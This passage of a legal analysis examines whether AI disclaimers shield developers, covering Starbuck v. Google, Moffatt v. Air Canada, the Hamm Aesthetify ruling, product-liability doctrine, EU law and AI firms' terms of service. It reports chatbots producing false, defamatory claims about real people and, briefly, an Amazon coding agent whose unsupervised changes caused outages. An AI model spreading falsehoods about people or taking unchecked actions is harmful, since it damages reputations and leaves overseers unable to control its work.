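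On July 24, 2026, the court refused to dismiss the case. At this stage a Delaware judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and asks only whether the plaintiff could possibly win. The court therefore did not find that Google did anything wrong. It also did not decide whether an AI system's output can be defamatory, because Google accepted for the purposes of the motion that it can.

Google argued that no reasonable person who had seen its disclaimers would rely on the output, and that a company that warns of errors isn't acting with malice. The court didn't rule on either argument. Starbuck's complaint hadn't mentioned any disclaimer, and Google hadn't attached one as an exhibit. Google asked the judge to accept the disclaimers' contents without formal evidence, but she declined. She couldn't tell what the notices had said, how prominent they were or whether the people who read about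 Starbuck had seen them.

Those questions were easy to answer in *Walters*, which involved one reader and a full record of what he saw. They will be harder for Google to answer if the statements reached many people through different products. Starbuck alleges an audience of 2,843,917 users, a figure that came from Google's own AI. Google objected that Starbuck couldn't accuse the AI of habitually making things up and also rely on its figure. The objection is sensible, since a chatbot may well invent such a number, but the judge let the allegation stand because she couldn't assume, without evidence, that the AI had never been accurate.

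Even if Google proves what its notices said, it will face difficulties that OpenAI did not. Under Delaware law, it is enough that a reader would understand the statement's defamatory meaning, even without proof that a reader believed it. Starbuck also says that two people approached him about the AI's claims. One asked whether assault allegations were true, and the other said they believed he had taken part in the January 6, 2021, riot at the US Capitol.

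Starbuck had also complained before the first of the 22 statements. He posted about false statements by Bard, an earlier Google chatbot, in December 2023 and about Google's AI again in February 2024. Google's legal department then received letters from him on or shortly after July 31 and August 12, 2025. The letters' contents aren't in the record, but the judge reasoned that they might have identified the same falsehoods and that the responsible employees might have done nothing. A general warning that AI makes mistakes is a weak defense against the claim that a company knew about a particular error and didn't fix it.

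The complaint also alleges that Google designed its AI to defame Starbuck. Its evidence is again the AI's own "admission." The judge called the theory sensational but allowed it to proceed, and said Google had cited no case on how a disclaimer affects a claim of intentional falsehood.

Finally, Google argued that Starbuck hadn't alleged the kind of damage that Tennessee, his home state, requires. The judge found his account of emotional distress, including fear of an attack on his family, sufficient. The ruling sent the case to discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence. To win, Starbuck will need clear and convincing proof that the specific people responsible at Google acted with actual malice.

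### Why warning the reader does little for the person defamed

Other users received the false answers about Walters, Starbuck and the Munich publishers. The subjects of such answers may never see the disclaimer, and they can't check an answer they don't know about, so the disclaimer protects them only if it changes what the reader does.

A disclaimer often won't make readers check an AI answer, because they have little to lose by not checking. Suppose an employer is choosing between two equally good applicants and reads in an AI summary that one of them once embezzled money. A disclaimer lowers the employer's belief in the accusation from 95% to 40%. The employer loses almost nothing by hiring the other applicant, so does that without checking, and would do the same at 10%. The earlier formula for when checking is worthwhile includes only the reader's own loss, *L*, which is close to zero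 for the employer even though the rejected applicant has lost a job.

The law professor Eugene Volokh argues in *Large Libel Models?* (2023) that a general warning about AI mistakes doesn't by itself excuse a defamatory answer. Defamation law likewise doesn't excuse people who pass on a false accusation merely because they call it a rumor or admit they may be misremembering, since readers can still think worse of the person accused. Volokh allows that a label might work if it made clear that the output wasn't a factual claim at all, but AI companies promote their systems as sources of accurate information and are unlikely to want to label them as fiction.

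Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley say a disclaimer is effective only if it leads the user to understand the output as untrue, which supports the same conclusion. Few developers could meet this condition with a general notice and still have a viable product, because the notice would have to persuade users to disbelieve the answers they came for.

The best reply is that a warning sometimes prevents the harm. Riehl didn't believe ChatGPT, so Walters's reputation didn't suffer, and it would be odd to make OpenAI pay. But a court can rule for OpenAI without giving the disclaimer any legal force of its own. In England and Wales, Tedone explains, a claimant must show that a statement caused or was likely to cause serious harm to their reputation. That would be hard if the only person who read the statement didn't believe it. Under such a test, a warning helps the developer only if it makes readers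 doubt the falsehood.

Volokh would also have the law consider whether a company takes reasonable steps to block a specific falsehood once someone reports it. A standing disclaimer would be no substitute. Both the Munich publishers and Starbuck say they complained and the false statements continued. Because the publishers had complained, the Munich court did not decide whether a company's duty to check an overview begins only with a complaint. It rejected Google's position that the duty should cover only obvious violations, since Google could compare an overview with its sources without contacting anyone.

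### Chatbots on company websites

Unlike people defamed by a company's chatbot, customers who rely on it can see a warning and sometimes check the answer. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, involved Jake Moffatt, who was booking flights after a grandmother's death. Air Canada's chatbot indicated that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after traveling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline didn't allow applications after travel and refused the refund.

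Air Canada had no disclaimer to rely on, but it had something similar, a link in the chatbot's answer to a page with the correct policy. The tribunal asked why that page was inherently more trustworthy than the chatbot and why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. It found that Air Canada was negligent and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

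The tribunal also rejected Air Canada's two other defenses. It understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission." The airline also cited contract terms in its tariff, which sets out its fare rules, but never produced them.

*Moffatt* leaves more room for a disclaimer than the Munich judgment does, because the claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which requires that the customer's reliance be reasonable. A prominent line such as "Confirm all fares on our policy page" would have answered the tribunal's question about why customers should double-check. But the airline would then have had to explain the purpose of a chatbot that customers couldn't rely on for a simple question about refunds.

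DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a possible trend toward courts "effectively holding companies strictly liable" for what their chatbots tell customers. The tribunal in the Air Canada case formally applied a negligence standard, but it had little evidence of carelessness beyond the wrong answer itself, because Air Canada provided no information about the nature of its chatbot. A company that presented expert testimony like OpenAI's in Georgia might do better.

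The second case in the law firm's comparison comes from the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany. Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment business, had a chatbot that answered questions and booked appointments. In April 2025 the chatbot said that the two doctors who run the company were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Neither had completed specialist training, and two other titles it gave them don't exist. A consumer association sued under Germany's law against unfair competition.

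Aesthetify argued that the false answers wouldn't influence anyone's decision, because people know that AI makes mistakes and would also read the doctors' accurate profiles on the website. The court replied that people don't generally know this about AI, and that many particularly trust computer-generated answers because they think machines make fewer mistakes than people. It added that if customers distrusted the chatbot, the company would surely not have put it on its website. The judges cited no evidence about what consumers believe, and Aesthetify had offered none. The judgment mentions no displayed disclaimer, so the company's argument about AI mistakes relied on what the public supposedly knows.

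A contractor had built the chatbot. Aesthetify said the contractor trained it only on company material, which contained no false claims about the doctors' qualifications. The court still held Aesthetify responsible because it had put the chatbot into service and could control how it communicated. Aesthetify and Air Canada were both operators, and neither ruling decides what liability the developer of the underlying AI might have.

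After the first complaint, the company switched off the chatbot, then added an instruction to answer neutrally when users asked about specialists and a filter that suppressed the German word for "specialist." The court held this against the company, reasoning that because the changes had been so easy, it could reasonably have made them before launch. The crude filter stops the chatbot from inventing specialist titles, but it presumably also blocks true statements about any qualified specialists on the staff.

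The court ordered Aesthetify to stop the false claims and pay the association €260 for its warning letter, plus the costs of the lawsuit. The court ruled on May 12, 2026, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). The ruling was not yet final in June, and the court had allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

### What separates the outcomes

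| Case | Who complained | What the reader knew | Whose words they were | Was fault required? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Walters* | Person named in the answer, with no damages | Knew ChatGPT's faults and didn't believe it | Not the deciding issue | Yes | Developer won |
| Hangzhou | User, with no harm shown | Had reminders and found the right answer | The chatbot's promise wasn't the company's | Yes | Developer won |
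| Munich | Companies named in the answer | Had no reason to check | Google's | No, for an injunction | Google lost and said it would appeal |
| *Starbuck* | Person named in the answers | Undecided | Undecided | Yes | Case continues |
| *Moffatt* | Customer who overpaid | Had no reason to doubt the answer | Air Canada's | Yes | Operator lost |
| Hamm | Consumer association | Tended to trust the chatbot | The company's | No, for an injunction | Operator lost, appeal allowed |

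In both cases that the developer won, the reader had caught the error and no one could show a loss. The courts gave weight to the warnings but did not have to decide what happens when a reader sees a warning, believes the false answer anyway and causes serious harm. *Starbuck* may raise that question if Google can show who saw its notices.

The courts also considered different readers. The Georgia court looked at a reader in the position of Riehl, a well-informed journalist, while the German courts in Munich and Hamm asked about ordinary users and found that they had little reason to doubt what they read. A disclaimer protects a developer much more under the Georgia approach, at least when the reader is an expert. Most readers of a search summary know less about its subject than Riehl knew about the foundation.

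When a court treats an AI's answer as the company's own words, it is awkward for the company to argue that users know AI makes mistakes, because it is then saying that people shouldn't have believed what it told them. The Berlin court avoided this problem by treating the summaries as reports of what other websites say. This is why it matters so much to search companies whether courts treat the summaries as the companies' own words.

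When a claim requires fault, a warning can help show that the company took care, as it did in Georgia and Hangzhou. In the two German cases that companies lost, fault didn't matter, but the plaintiffs sought an order to stop rather than compensation, so the companies had little to pay. An order backed by fines gives a company a strong reason to remove the falsehood in dispute, as Aesthetify did with its filter, but much less reason to look for errors nobody has reported.

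## Statutes and liability rules on warnings and product defects

Some legal rules set in advance how a warning affects a firm's duty. A warning may end the duty, so that anyone who ignored it has no claim, it may serve as one piece of evidence that the firm did enough, or it may have no effect. A developer that can end its duty with a warning under the chat box has no legal reason to fix the errors the warning describes.

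### The American Restatements

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and law professors, publishes summaries of the law called Restatements, which bind a court only if that court adopts them. Under Section 402A of the Second Restatement (1965), sellers are strictly liable for physical harm from defective, unreasonably dangerous products. Comment j, an explanatory note to the section, says that a seller who gives a warning may "reasonably assume that it will be read and heeded," and that a product is not defective if it is safe for people who follow the warning. Read literally, the comment lets a seller meet its duty by giving such a warning.

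Under comment l to section 2 of the Third Restatement (1998), a maker that can reasonably build a safer design must do so, and may not rely instead on a warning that leaves much of the risk in place. This is because a warning may not reach users, and those who see it may be inattentive or not motivated enough to follow it. If no safer design is reasonably possible, an adequate warning will normally be enough. Applied to AI, this rule would let a developer rely on a warning for hallucinations nobody knows how to prevent, but would require it to fix those it could remove with a known and affordable technique.

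The choice between the comments decided *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (Texas Supreme Court, 1998). A 16-inch truck tire exploded while Roberto Martinez was mounting it on a 16.5-inch rim. A red and yellow label on the tire, with a picture of a worker flying through the air, warned users never to combine those sizes. Martinez ignored every instruction on the label, although he believed the rim was 16 inches because he had just taken a 16-inch tire off it.

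Martinez argued that Goodrich could have used a stronger bead (the wire-reinforced edge that holds a tire to its rim), not that the label was inadequate. His expert testified that the technology was widely available by 1975 and that Goodyear was using it in some truck tires by 1977. Goodrich adopted it for some of its own in 1991, a year after it made the tire that injured Martinez. One of the companies that later formed Goodrich had tested the mismatch in 1976 for the stated purpose of developing evidence for lawsuits over broken beads.

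Goodrich asked the court to apply comment j, but the court refused and upheld the compensatory award. The jury had set those damages at $5.5 million before deductions. The dissenting justices thought the label made the tire reasonably safe as a matter of law, and noted that few reported accidents involved tires that carried it. The majority agreed that this was relevant and might persuade many juries, but left it to the jury to weigh. In Texas, a warning therefore helps a manufacturer meet its duty but does not end that duty.

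Developers can still defend themselves under the Texas rule, because the injured person must show that the safety benefits of the alternative design foreseeably outweigh its drawbacks, including any loss of usefulness. A chatbot that declined to answer most medical questions would make fewer medical errors, but its developer could argue that the change would make the product much less useful to people who ask sensible questions and get good answers.

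A year later, a federal appeals court applying Maryland law relied on comment j in *Hood v. Ryobi America Corporation* (Chief Judge Wilkinson, 1999). It ruled against Wilson Hood, who had removed the blade guards from a new saw because they kept it from cutting through a thick piece of wood. He worked without them for about 20 minutes, until the blade flew off and partly amputated his thumb. The saw and its manual carried at least seven warnings against using it unguarded, and Hood admitted reading most of them.

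The two rulings conflict less than their use of the comments suggests. Hood had altered the saw, which was enough to defeat his design claim under Maryland law. Wilkinson also acknowledged the worry behind comment l, that makers of dangerous products could escape liability by "slapping warning labels" on them. He cited an earlier Maryland case, *Klein v. Sears*, in which such a defense failed. The saws in that case had no blade guards, and the court found warnings such as "never leave tool running unattended" too vague to excuse the lack of guards.

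Most people whom a chatbot misleads are more like Martinez than Hood. Someone who believes a wrong dosage has used the product as sold. Hood's removal of the guards is closer to tricking a chatbot into ignoring its safety rules. The usual notice, "AI can make mistakes," is also closer to the vague warnings in *Klein* than to Ryobi's, because it doesn't identify the answer to avoid, whereas Ryobi told users exactly what not to do. Even comment j protects only a product that is safe for people who follow the warning, and a patient who has no means of checking a diagnosis can't follow an instruction to check it.

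Developers can take one useful argument from *Hood*. Hood wanted the labels to explain that the blade could detach, and Wilkinson replied that labels covering every possible accident become too long to read. That is a fair reason to prefer a short notice to a page of small print, but a weaker one against requiring a targeted warning, which appears only beside doubtful answers and so adds little clutter.

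According to Hoffman (2017), courts have also inverted comment j into a "heeding presumption" against sellers. If a product lacked an adequate warning, the court presumes that the injured person would have followed one, and the seller must prove otherwise. A developer that posts no warning may face this presumption, so it has good reason to post one even if it doubts that anybody reads warnings.

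### Lowering expectations to pass the test

According to Jotwell, a site where law professors review legal scholarship, the consumer-expectations test governed section 402A. A maker can pass that test by making the product safer or by leading ordinary users to expect less of it.

Suppose the system that is right 85% of the time when users expect 95% causes $100 of physical harm with every wrong answer, and nobody checks its answers. The developer could reach 95% by spending $600 per hundred answers. If a court finds the present system defective because it falls short of expectations, the developer owes $1,500 per hundred answers. It can avoid this liability by spending the $600 or, for almost nothing, by issuing a notice that convinces users to expect 15 errors per hundred. The notice saves the developer $600 and leaves users with $1,000 more harm than the better system would have caused,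 unless they start checking.

Under the risk-utility test, a court could find the system defective for lacking the $600 improvement, whatever users expect, because the improvement would prevent $1,000 of harm. The notice still matters if it changes what users do. If it led them to catch half of all wrong answers, the improvement would prevent only $500 of harm and would no longer be worth its cost. The improvement breaks even when users catch 40% of wrong answers, or a higher share if a better system would also spare them some of the checking. A notice that nobody acts on should not help the developer under this test, provided the jury looks at what users do and doesn't assume that they heed warnings.

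Widespread knowledge of a danger can have a similar effect to a notice. According to FindLaw, a legal information site, some American courts don't require makers to remove obvious dangers from their designs, although Texas allows liability for them. In a state with the more lenient rule, a developer could argue that everyone now knows chatbots invent things. If a court agreed, news coverage of hallucinations would reduce the developer's legal duty without any change to the product or its interface.

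### Whether a chatbot is a product

These tests apply only to products, and American courts have not settled whether a chatbot is one. The leading decision is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal case in Florida. A mother sued the company behind Character.AI, an app on which her 14-year-old son had talked with chatbots playing fictional characters before he died by suicide. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* reports that the company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that its chatbot was software, not a tangible good. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the suit.

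*New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026) sets out Conway's reasoning. Courts generally don't treat words and ideas as products. One court had rejected a product claim against the maker of the video game *Mortal Kombat* because the alleged harm came from the game's expressive content. Another had treated the Lyft ride-hailing app as a product because the claim concerned a defect in the app itself. Conway drew the same distinction and treated Character.AI as a product insofar as the mother's claims arose from defects in the app, not from ideas or expressions within it.

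A hallucination is hard to classify as either expression or design. A false statement about a drug is expression, but the developer chose how to train the model, whether it would look up sources, and how readily it would answer when its confidence was low. A plaintiff would probably do better to challenge those design choices than the statement. *Garcia* didn't test this approach, because it wasn't a case about factual errors, and the parties announced a settlement in January 2026.

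A complaint filed in May 2026 presents hallucinations as a product hazard. It concerns a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, which the gunman allegedly planned with ChatGPT's help. According to Rinkerman's summary, the complaint lists fabricated outputs that appear authoritative, false citations, and a way of presenting answers that foreseeably leads users to rely on them. It also cites OpenAI's descriptions of ChatGPT as a product.

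OpenAI has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over the shooting, arguing among other things that ChatGPT can't be considered a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. In a group of California cases, it called ChatGPT a "software based service," a label that the National Law Review expects to be decisive if a court accepts it. Google similarly argued in another suit that chatbots' changing outputs are not suitable targets for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). Families were still pursuing their cases in San Francisco in December 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

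Chambers reads *Garcia* as part of a trend of courts looking at how software functions, as they had already done with social media platforms. But these are decisions on early motions, before anyone has proved a defect. *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, raises the more basic objection that most injury claims, including those for negligence, would probably fail if the First Amendment protects what chatbots write. Conway said only that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that Character.AI's output is speech.

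If courts treat chatbots as services, users must generally prove negligence, and a warning can count as part of reasonable care, as it did in Hangzhou. If courts treat them as products, the developer must still warn the right people. The mother in *Garcia* alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers, but a notice inside a teenager's chat window might never reach a parent.

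### The European Union's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable without fault. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market from that date. A 1985 directive continues to govern older products, but a chatbot released earlier can come under the new rules if an update substantially modifies it.

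Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that "a person is entitled to expect." Actual expectations matter more in the American consumer-expectations test. A developer can persuade people to expect 15 errors in a hundred answers without changing what they are entitled to expect. According to the directive's recitals, its explanatory preamble, courts must assess the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect. What one well-informed user knew, which helped OpenAI so much in *Walters*, should therefore carry little weight in deciding whether the product is defective.

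Under the recitals, a warning alone does not make an otherwise defective product safe, and a maker can't avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects." Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as the mistakes of a machine operator who loses concentration. A developer would therefore struggle to argue that no one could have foreseen users skipping the check its notice recommends.

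A notice still has some influence on whether a product is defective, because courts must consider the product's labeling, instructions and presentation. A chatbot sold as a brainstorming aid creates lower safety expectations than one sold to help nurses calculate doses. An honest developer can therefore use a notice to limit a product's purpose fairly. A notice could also help a less honest developer that labels its product a brainstorming aid when the product encourages users to ask medical questions, though courts must also consider reasonably foreseeable use.

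A developer can't use its terms of service to exclude or limit this liability toward an injured person. It can argue that the person was partly at fault, and a court that agrees may reduce or refuse compensation. A clear, specific warning that the user ignored would support that argument more than a general one, since most people given only a general warning would still act on an answer that seemed sound.

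However, if a defective AI system and a doctor's careless failure to check it together injure a patient, the doctor's mistake does not reduce the developer's liability to the patient. In De Chiara and colleagues' model, moving liability to the developer improved the AI but led doctors to stop checking it. The directive reduces that risk by allowing national law to make the doctor share the cost, either directly or through a later claim by the developer.

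Proving a defect in an AI system could be very difficult for an ordinary person, so the European Union also eased the burden of proof. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes a defect if the developer refuses. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect is likely. These rules could reveal how much a developer spent on reliability, which buyers in the economic models couldn't see.

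A developer may escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Hallucination notices could weaken this defense, because a company that has told users for years that its system makes things up will find it hard to call the problem undiscoverable. It might still make that argument about an unusual failure. The directive also protects developers by providing that the existence of a better product does not by itself make an older one defective.

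#### The losses it leaves out

The strict approach to warnings applies only to death and injury (including medically recognized psychological damage), damage to property that the owner doesn't use exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data that isn't used for work. If an AI agent wiped a family's photo collection, the family could have a claim under these rules, but an accountant who lost a client's files to the same agent would not.

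The recitals exclude pure economic loss, meaning lost money that doesn't follow from an injury or from damage to property or data. Damage to reputation isn't on the list of covered harms either. Moffatt's overpriced ticket would not qualify, nor would the false accusations against Walters. The Munich publishers could not recover because only natural persons can. Starbuck's emotional distress might count if it were a medically recognized condition, but the damage to his reputation would not. Much of the harm in chatbot lawsuits so far therefore falls outside the directive. Victims can still sue under national laws on contracts, negligence or defamation, where a disclaimer may carry more weight.

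Another limit resembles the dividing line in *Garcia*. The recitals treat AI systems as software, and so as products, but they also state that information, such as the content of media files and e-books, is not a product. A developer could therefore argue that a wrong answer is only information. But a chatbot probably differs from an e-book, because the software produces the error as it runs, and the recitals hold makers responsible for harmful behavior by software they designed to behave in unexpected ways. The recitals' examples don't settle the matter. The developer's argument will be strongest where a user reads a false answer and then acts on it, since a system that deletes files or controls a machine causes harm more directly.

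### Accuracy duties in the AI Act and the GDPR

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties that apply before an injury, whereas liability law applies after one. The Act treats some uses of AI as high-risk, such as screening job applicants and assessing whether people can repay loans. Article 15 requires systems for those uses to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must state in the instructions. Article 14 requires providers to design them so that people can oversee them and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking.

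Article 9 ranks the remedies much as comment l does. The provider must first remove or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. It must then add controls for the remaining risks and give the operator information and, where appropriate, training. A warning is therefore required but can't replace feasible improvements. The meaning of "appropriate" accuracy is open to argument, and a provider that truthfully declares a low figure has at least met the duty to declare it.

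General-purpose chatbots usually fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk group. Article 50 requires their providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Users don't learn from this how often the system is wrong. The Act, as adopted in 2024, set August 2, 2026, as the starting date for Article 50 and most of the high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties to December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest, depending on the system, so the original date is not a reliable guide to when those duties will apply.

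The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) may do more for people whom a chatbot falsely describes. Article 5 requires personal data to be accurate, and firms must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data. Firms owe this duty to the person described, even if that person never saw the chatbot or its notice. The GDPR doesn't protect companies, so the Munich publishers couldn't have used it.

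The Austrian privacy group noyb has filed complaints against OpenAI on this basis. The first, in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT got wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it couldn't correct the date and could only block certain answers. The second, in March 2025, concerned a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT falsely described as having murdered two of his children, in an answer that also included true details about his family and home town. noyb argues that a firm that spreads false personal information doesn't comply with the law just by warning that the information may be untrue.

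A complaint gives only one side's view of what the law requires. But a task force of European data protection authorities reached a similar conclusion in a May 2024 report on ChatGPT, finding that measures to make users aware of its limits are helpful but don't satisfy the accuracy principle. OpenAI's best reply is that the law requires only "every reasonable step." If no reasonable technique can correct one fact inside a model, blocking the false answer may be all the law can require. That defense would depend on what the firm did about the error, and a disclaimer would not be part of it.

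### Disclosure as a safe harbor

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, passed in 2024 and amended in 2025, requires businesses to tell consumers that they are dealing with generative AI if the consumers clearly ask. Licensed professionals must disclose this without being asked in some high-risk interactions. The act has a safe harbor that protects a business from enforcement of these requirements if its AI makes the disclosure clearly at the start of a conversation and throughout it.

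This safe harbor protects a business only from penalties for failing to disclose the AI, so the business can still be liable for what the AI tells people. The act also bars a business accused of violating Utah's consumer protection laws from defending itself on the ground that the AI made the statement. Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, which failed in British Columbia, would also fail in a Utah enforcement case.

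Under Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots, suppliers must meet a more demanding condition to gain a defense against certain claims. They must write, file and follow a policy on matters such as testing the chatbot and monitoring it for harm. This gives them a reason to do some work on the product, but a regulator can more easily verify that the policy exists than that the testing was good.

A notice can help a developer more under medical device law, because whether software is a device depends largely on its intended use. In the United States, a product intended to diagnose or treat disease is generally a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration may require evidence of its safety and effectiveness before sale. EU law similarly relies on the purpose the manufacturer states on the label, in the instructions and in promotional material. A notice that a chatbot's output is "not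 medical advice" is evidence that the developer doesn't intend a medical use, so it may help keep the chatbot outside the device rules.

The notice alone doesn't settle whether a chatbot is a medical device, because American regulators can also infer intent from a product's advertising, design and circumstances of sale. A developer that advertised its chatbot for identifying skin cancer couldn't rely on a notice denying any medical purpose. But knowing that customers use a product in an unapproved way does not by itself establish intent, so a developer that knows many people ask its general-purpose chatbot about their symptoms can still reasonably argue that it isn't selling a medical device.

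A notice that keeps software outside device regulation can save the developer a lot, because the developer may not have to show that the software works. A disclaimer in a negligence case, by contrast, affects who pays after an injury.

### Rules by the effect they give to a warning

| Effect of a warning | Rule | Conditions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Can end the duty | Comment j, Second Restatement | The product must be safe for people who follow the warning |
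| Can end the duty | Consumer-expectations test | The warning must lower what ordinary users expect |
| Ends the duty to disclose | Utah's safe harbor | Gives no protection against claims over false answers |
| Can help keep the duty from arising | Intended-use rules for medical devices | Advertising or design can contradict the notice |
| Counts toward the duty | Comment l, Third Restatement, and the risk-utility test | Can't replace a reasonable safer design, but is normally enough if none exists |
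| Counts toward the duty | Negligence | Forms part of reasonable care |
| Counts, but can't cure a defect | EU Product Liability Directive | Leaves out pure economic loss and reputation; ignoring a warning may reduce compensation |
| Required in addition to accuracy | AI Act, high-risk systems | Feasible design improvements come first |
| Leaves the duty untouched | GDPR accuracy principle, as the European task force reads it | Covers only personal data; firms must take every reasonable step |
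| Leaves the duty untouched | EU ban on contractual exclusion | Applies only to harm that the directive covers |

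## What AI firms say in their terms, interfaces and advertising

A developer that wants legal credit for a warning has to publish it, so anyone can compare a firm's contracts with its advertising. The comparison shows what firms do but not why, since either an honest engineer or a defensive lawyer could have written "AI can make mistakes." *Unmitigated?*, which examined public documents from 200 large companies, faces the same difficulty, because a company may manage a risk without disclosing it or disclose a risk without doing much about it. The best clues to a firm's motives are where it puts its warnings and what was happening when it changed them.

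### Terms of service

Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply outside Europe, users "must evaluate Output for accuracy" before using or sharing it. OpenAI supplies the service "as is" and doesn't promise accuracy. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), users should not rely on any output "without independently confirming" it. Anthropic adds that answers may be wrong "even if they appear accurate because of their level of detail or specificity." This warning is more useful than most because it points out that people shouldn't treat detail as a sign of accuracy.

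In its general agreement for consumer services, Microsoft (2025) offers the services "with all faults" and doesn't guarantee their accuracy. In separate terms for its Copilot chatbot, Microsoft (2025) asks people to check its output before making decisions or acting.

All three companies also cap what they will pay. The table shows the most a user could recover if the law allows the cap, assuming paying users have subscribed for at least a year at $20 a month.

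| Terms | Basis of the cap | Free user | User paying $20 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, outside Europe | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | $100 | $240 |
| Anthropic | 6 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | $100 | $120 |
| Microsoft | 1 month's fee, or $10 if the service is free | $10 | $20 |

Microsoft's cap comes from the 2025 edition of its agreement. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks contract changes, recorded the same cap in the edition that took effect on September 30, 2026.

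These caps remove a larger share of the developer's liability as the loss grows, whereas the disclaimers in the earlier economic example removed a fixed share. With a $240 cap, a subscriber who loses $300 could recover 80% of it, while one who loses $24,000 could recover 1%. A developer that expected courts to enforce its cap would therefore save very little in damages by preventing the most serious errors. Subscribers may recover even less, because OpenAI also excludes indirect and consequential losses, which could include much of what people lose by acting on a wrong answer.

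Small losses are unlikely to cost the developer much either. OpenAI's users outside Europe agree to settle disputes through arbitration unless they opt out within 30 days, and they give up the right to join a class action. They can still go to small claims court, but few people would do that over a $100 mistake.

The Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing?* (2023) is an older comparison of the terms that five developers, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, set for businesses building on their models. All five supplied their services "as is," disclaimed warranties of quality, reliability or accuracy, and excluded most types of damages. Anthropic's terms went furthest, because a business had to cover Anthropic's costs from almost any claim related to its use of the models, even if the business had broken no rule. These findings are now mainly of historical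 interest. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, was arguing that the AI Act should place duties directly on developers, but the clauses it listed are easy to recognize in the 2025 and 2026 documents.

#### The same warning under European law

OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* contain the same accuracy clause, with the same duty to check. But OpenAI promises its European users "reasonable skill and care" and accepts responsibility for reasonably foreseeable losses. The $100 cap applies only to business use, and users can sue in their local courts.

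The accuracy clause could help a European consumer who sues. A company that has told users in writing that answers may be false will struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen someone believing a false answer. OpenAI would likely reply that the user had agreed to check the answers but failed to do so.

The law firm EM Law (2026) describes a similar divide in the United Kingdom. A business customer that acknowledges in a contract that some output will be inaccurate may lose the right to sue over inaccuracies. Consumers have statutory rights that a contract can't remove, including the right to digital content that is fit for its purpose and matches its description. A British consumer could therefore cite a developer's description of its product to challenge its disclaimer.

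OpenAI keeps the warning in Europe, even though it protects the company less there. This suggests that OpenAI also means to inform people, but only weakly, since reusing a paragraph takes almost no effort.

#### Agents that act for the user

The duty to check is harder to meet when an AI system edits files or changes software by itself. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 policy documents covering nine AI coding tools. Two researchers independently coded how each document assigned ownership, responsibility and control of data. The providers consistently made users responsible for the correctness of the code, often in the same documents that gave users ownership of it. GitHub, for example, makes users fully responsible for the suggestions they accept from its Copilot coding tool.

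The contracts treat an agent's actions as the user's own, however little the user supervised them. Anthropic holds users responsible for all "Actions" the system takes for them, and Microsoft makes Copilot's users "solely responsible" for the results. This is reasonable for a tool that suggests one line of code at a time. When an agent rewrites forty files overnight, the user has the same responsibility but much more to check.

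Treude also found that product interfaces rarely display these duties, so a programmer may see them only when creating an account. The study is preliminary. It was based on tools with publicly available documents and did not examine whether courts would enforce the clauses.

TechSpot reports that Amazon engineers let an AI coding bot make changes without enough oversight, which led to at least two outages of the company's cloud service. Amazon later blamed user error rather than the AI, which suggests how companies may describe such failures.

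Some firms accept part of the risk. According to Treude, OpenAI protects enterprise customers against certain claims over output, but not if they "disabled, ignored, or did not use" relevant citation, filtering or safety features. This resembles the rule in De Chiara and colleagues' model that the developer pays only if the user has checked. OpenAI's promise is narrower, because it covers claims that other people bring against the customer, not the customer's own losses from a wrong answer. Loyal Agents, a project that compares contracts for AI agents, points out that a company building an agent on another firm's model can accept limited duties to its customers even when the model's developer accepts none. Broad disclaimers are therefore a commercial choice, although a start-up may be unable to afford to accept more liability.

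### Microsoft's "entertainment purposes" clause

Microsoft's Copilot terms that took effect on October 24, 2025, included the line "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only." In the next sentences, Microsoft warned that Copilot could make mistakes and told people not to rely on it for important advice. When the line attracted attention in 2026, a Microsoft spokesperson called it "legacy language" from Copilot's launch as a search companion in Bing. According to ITPro, the company said the wording no longer reflected how people used Copilot and would change in the next update.

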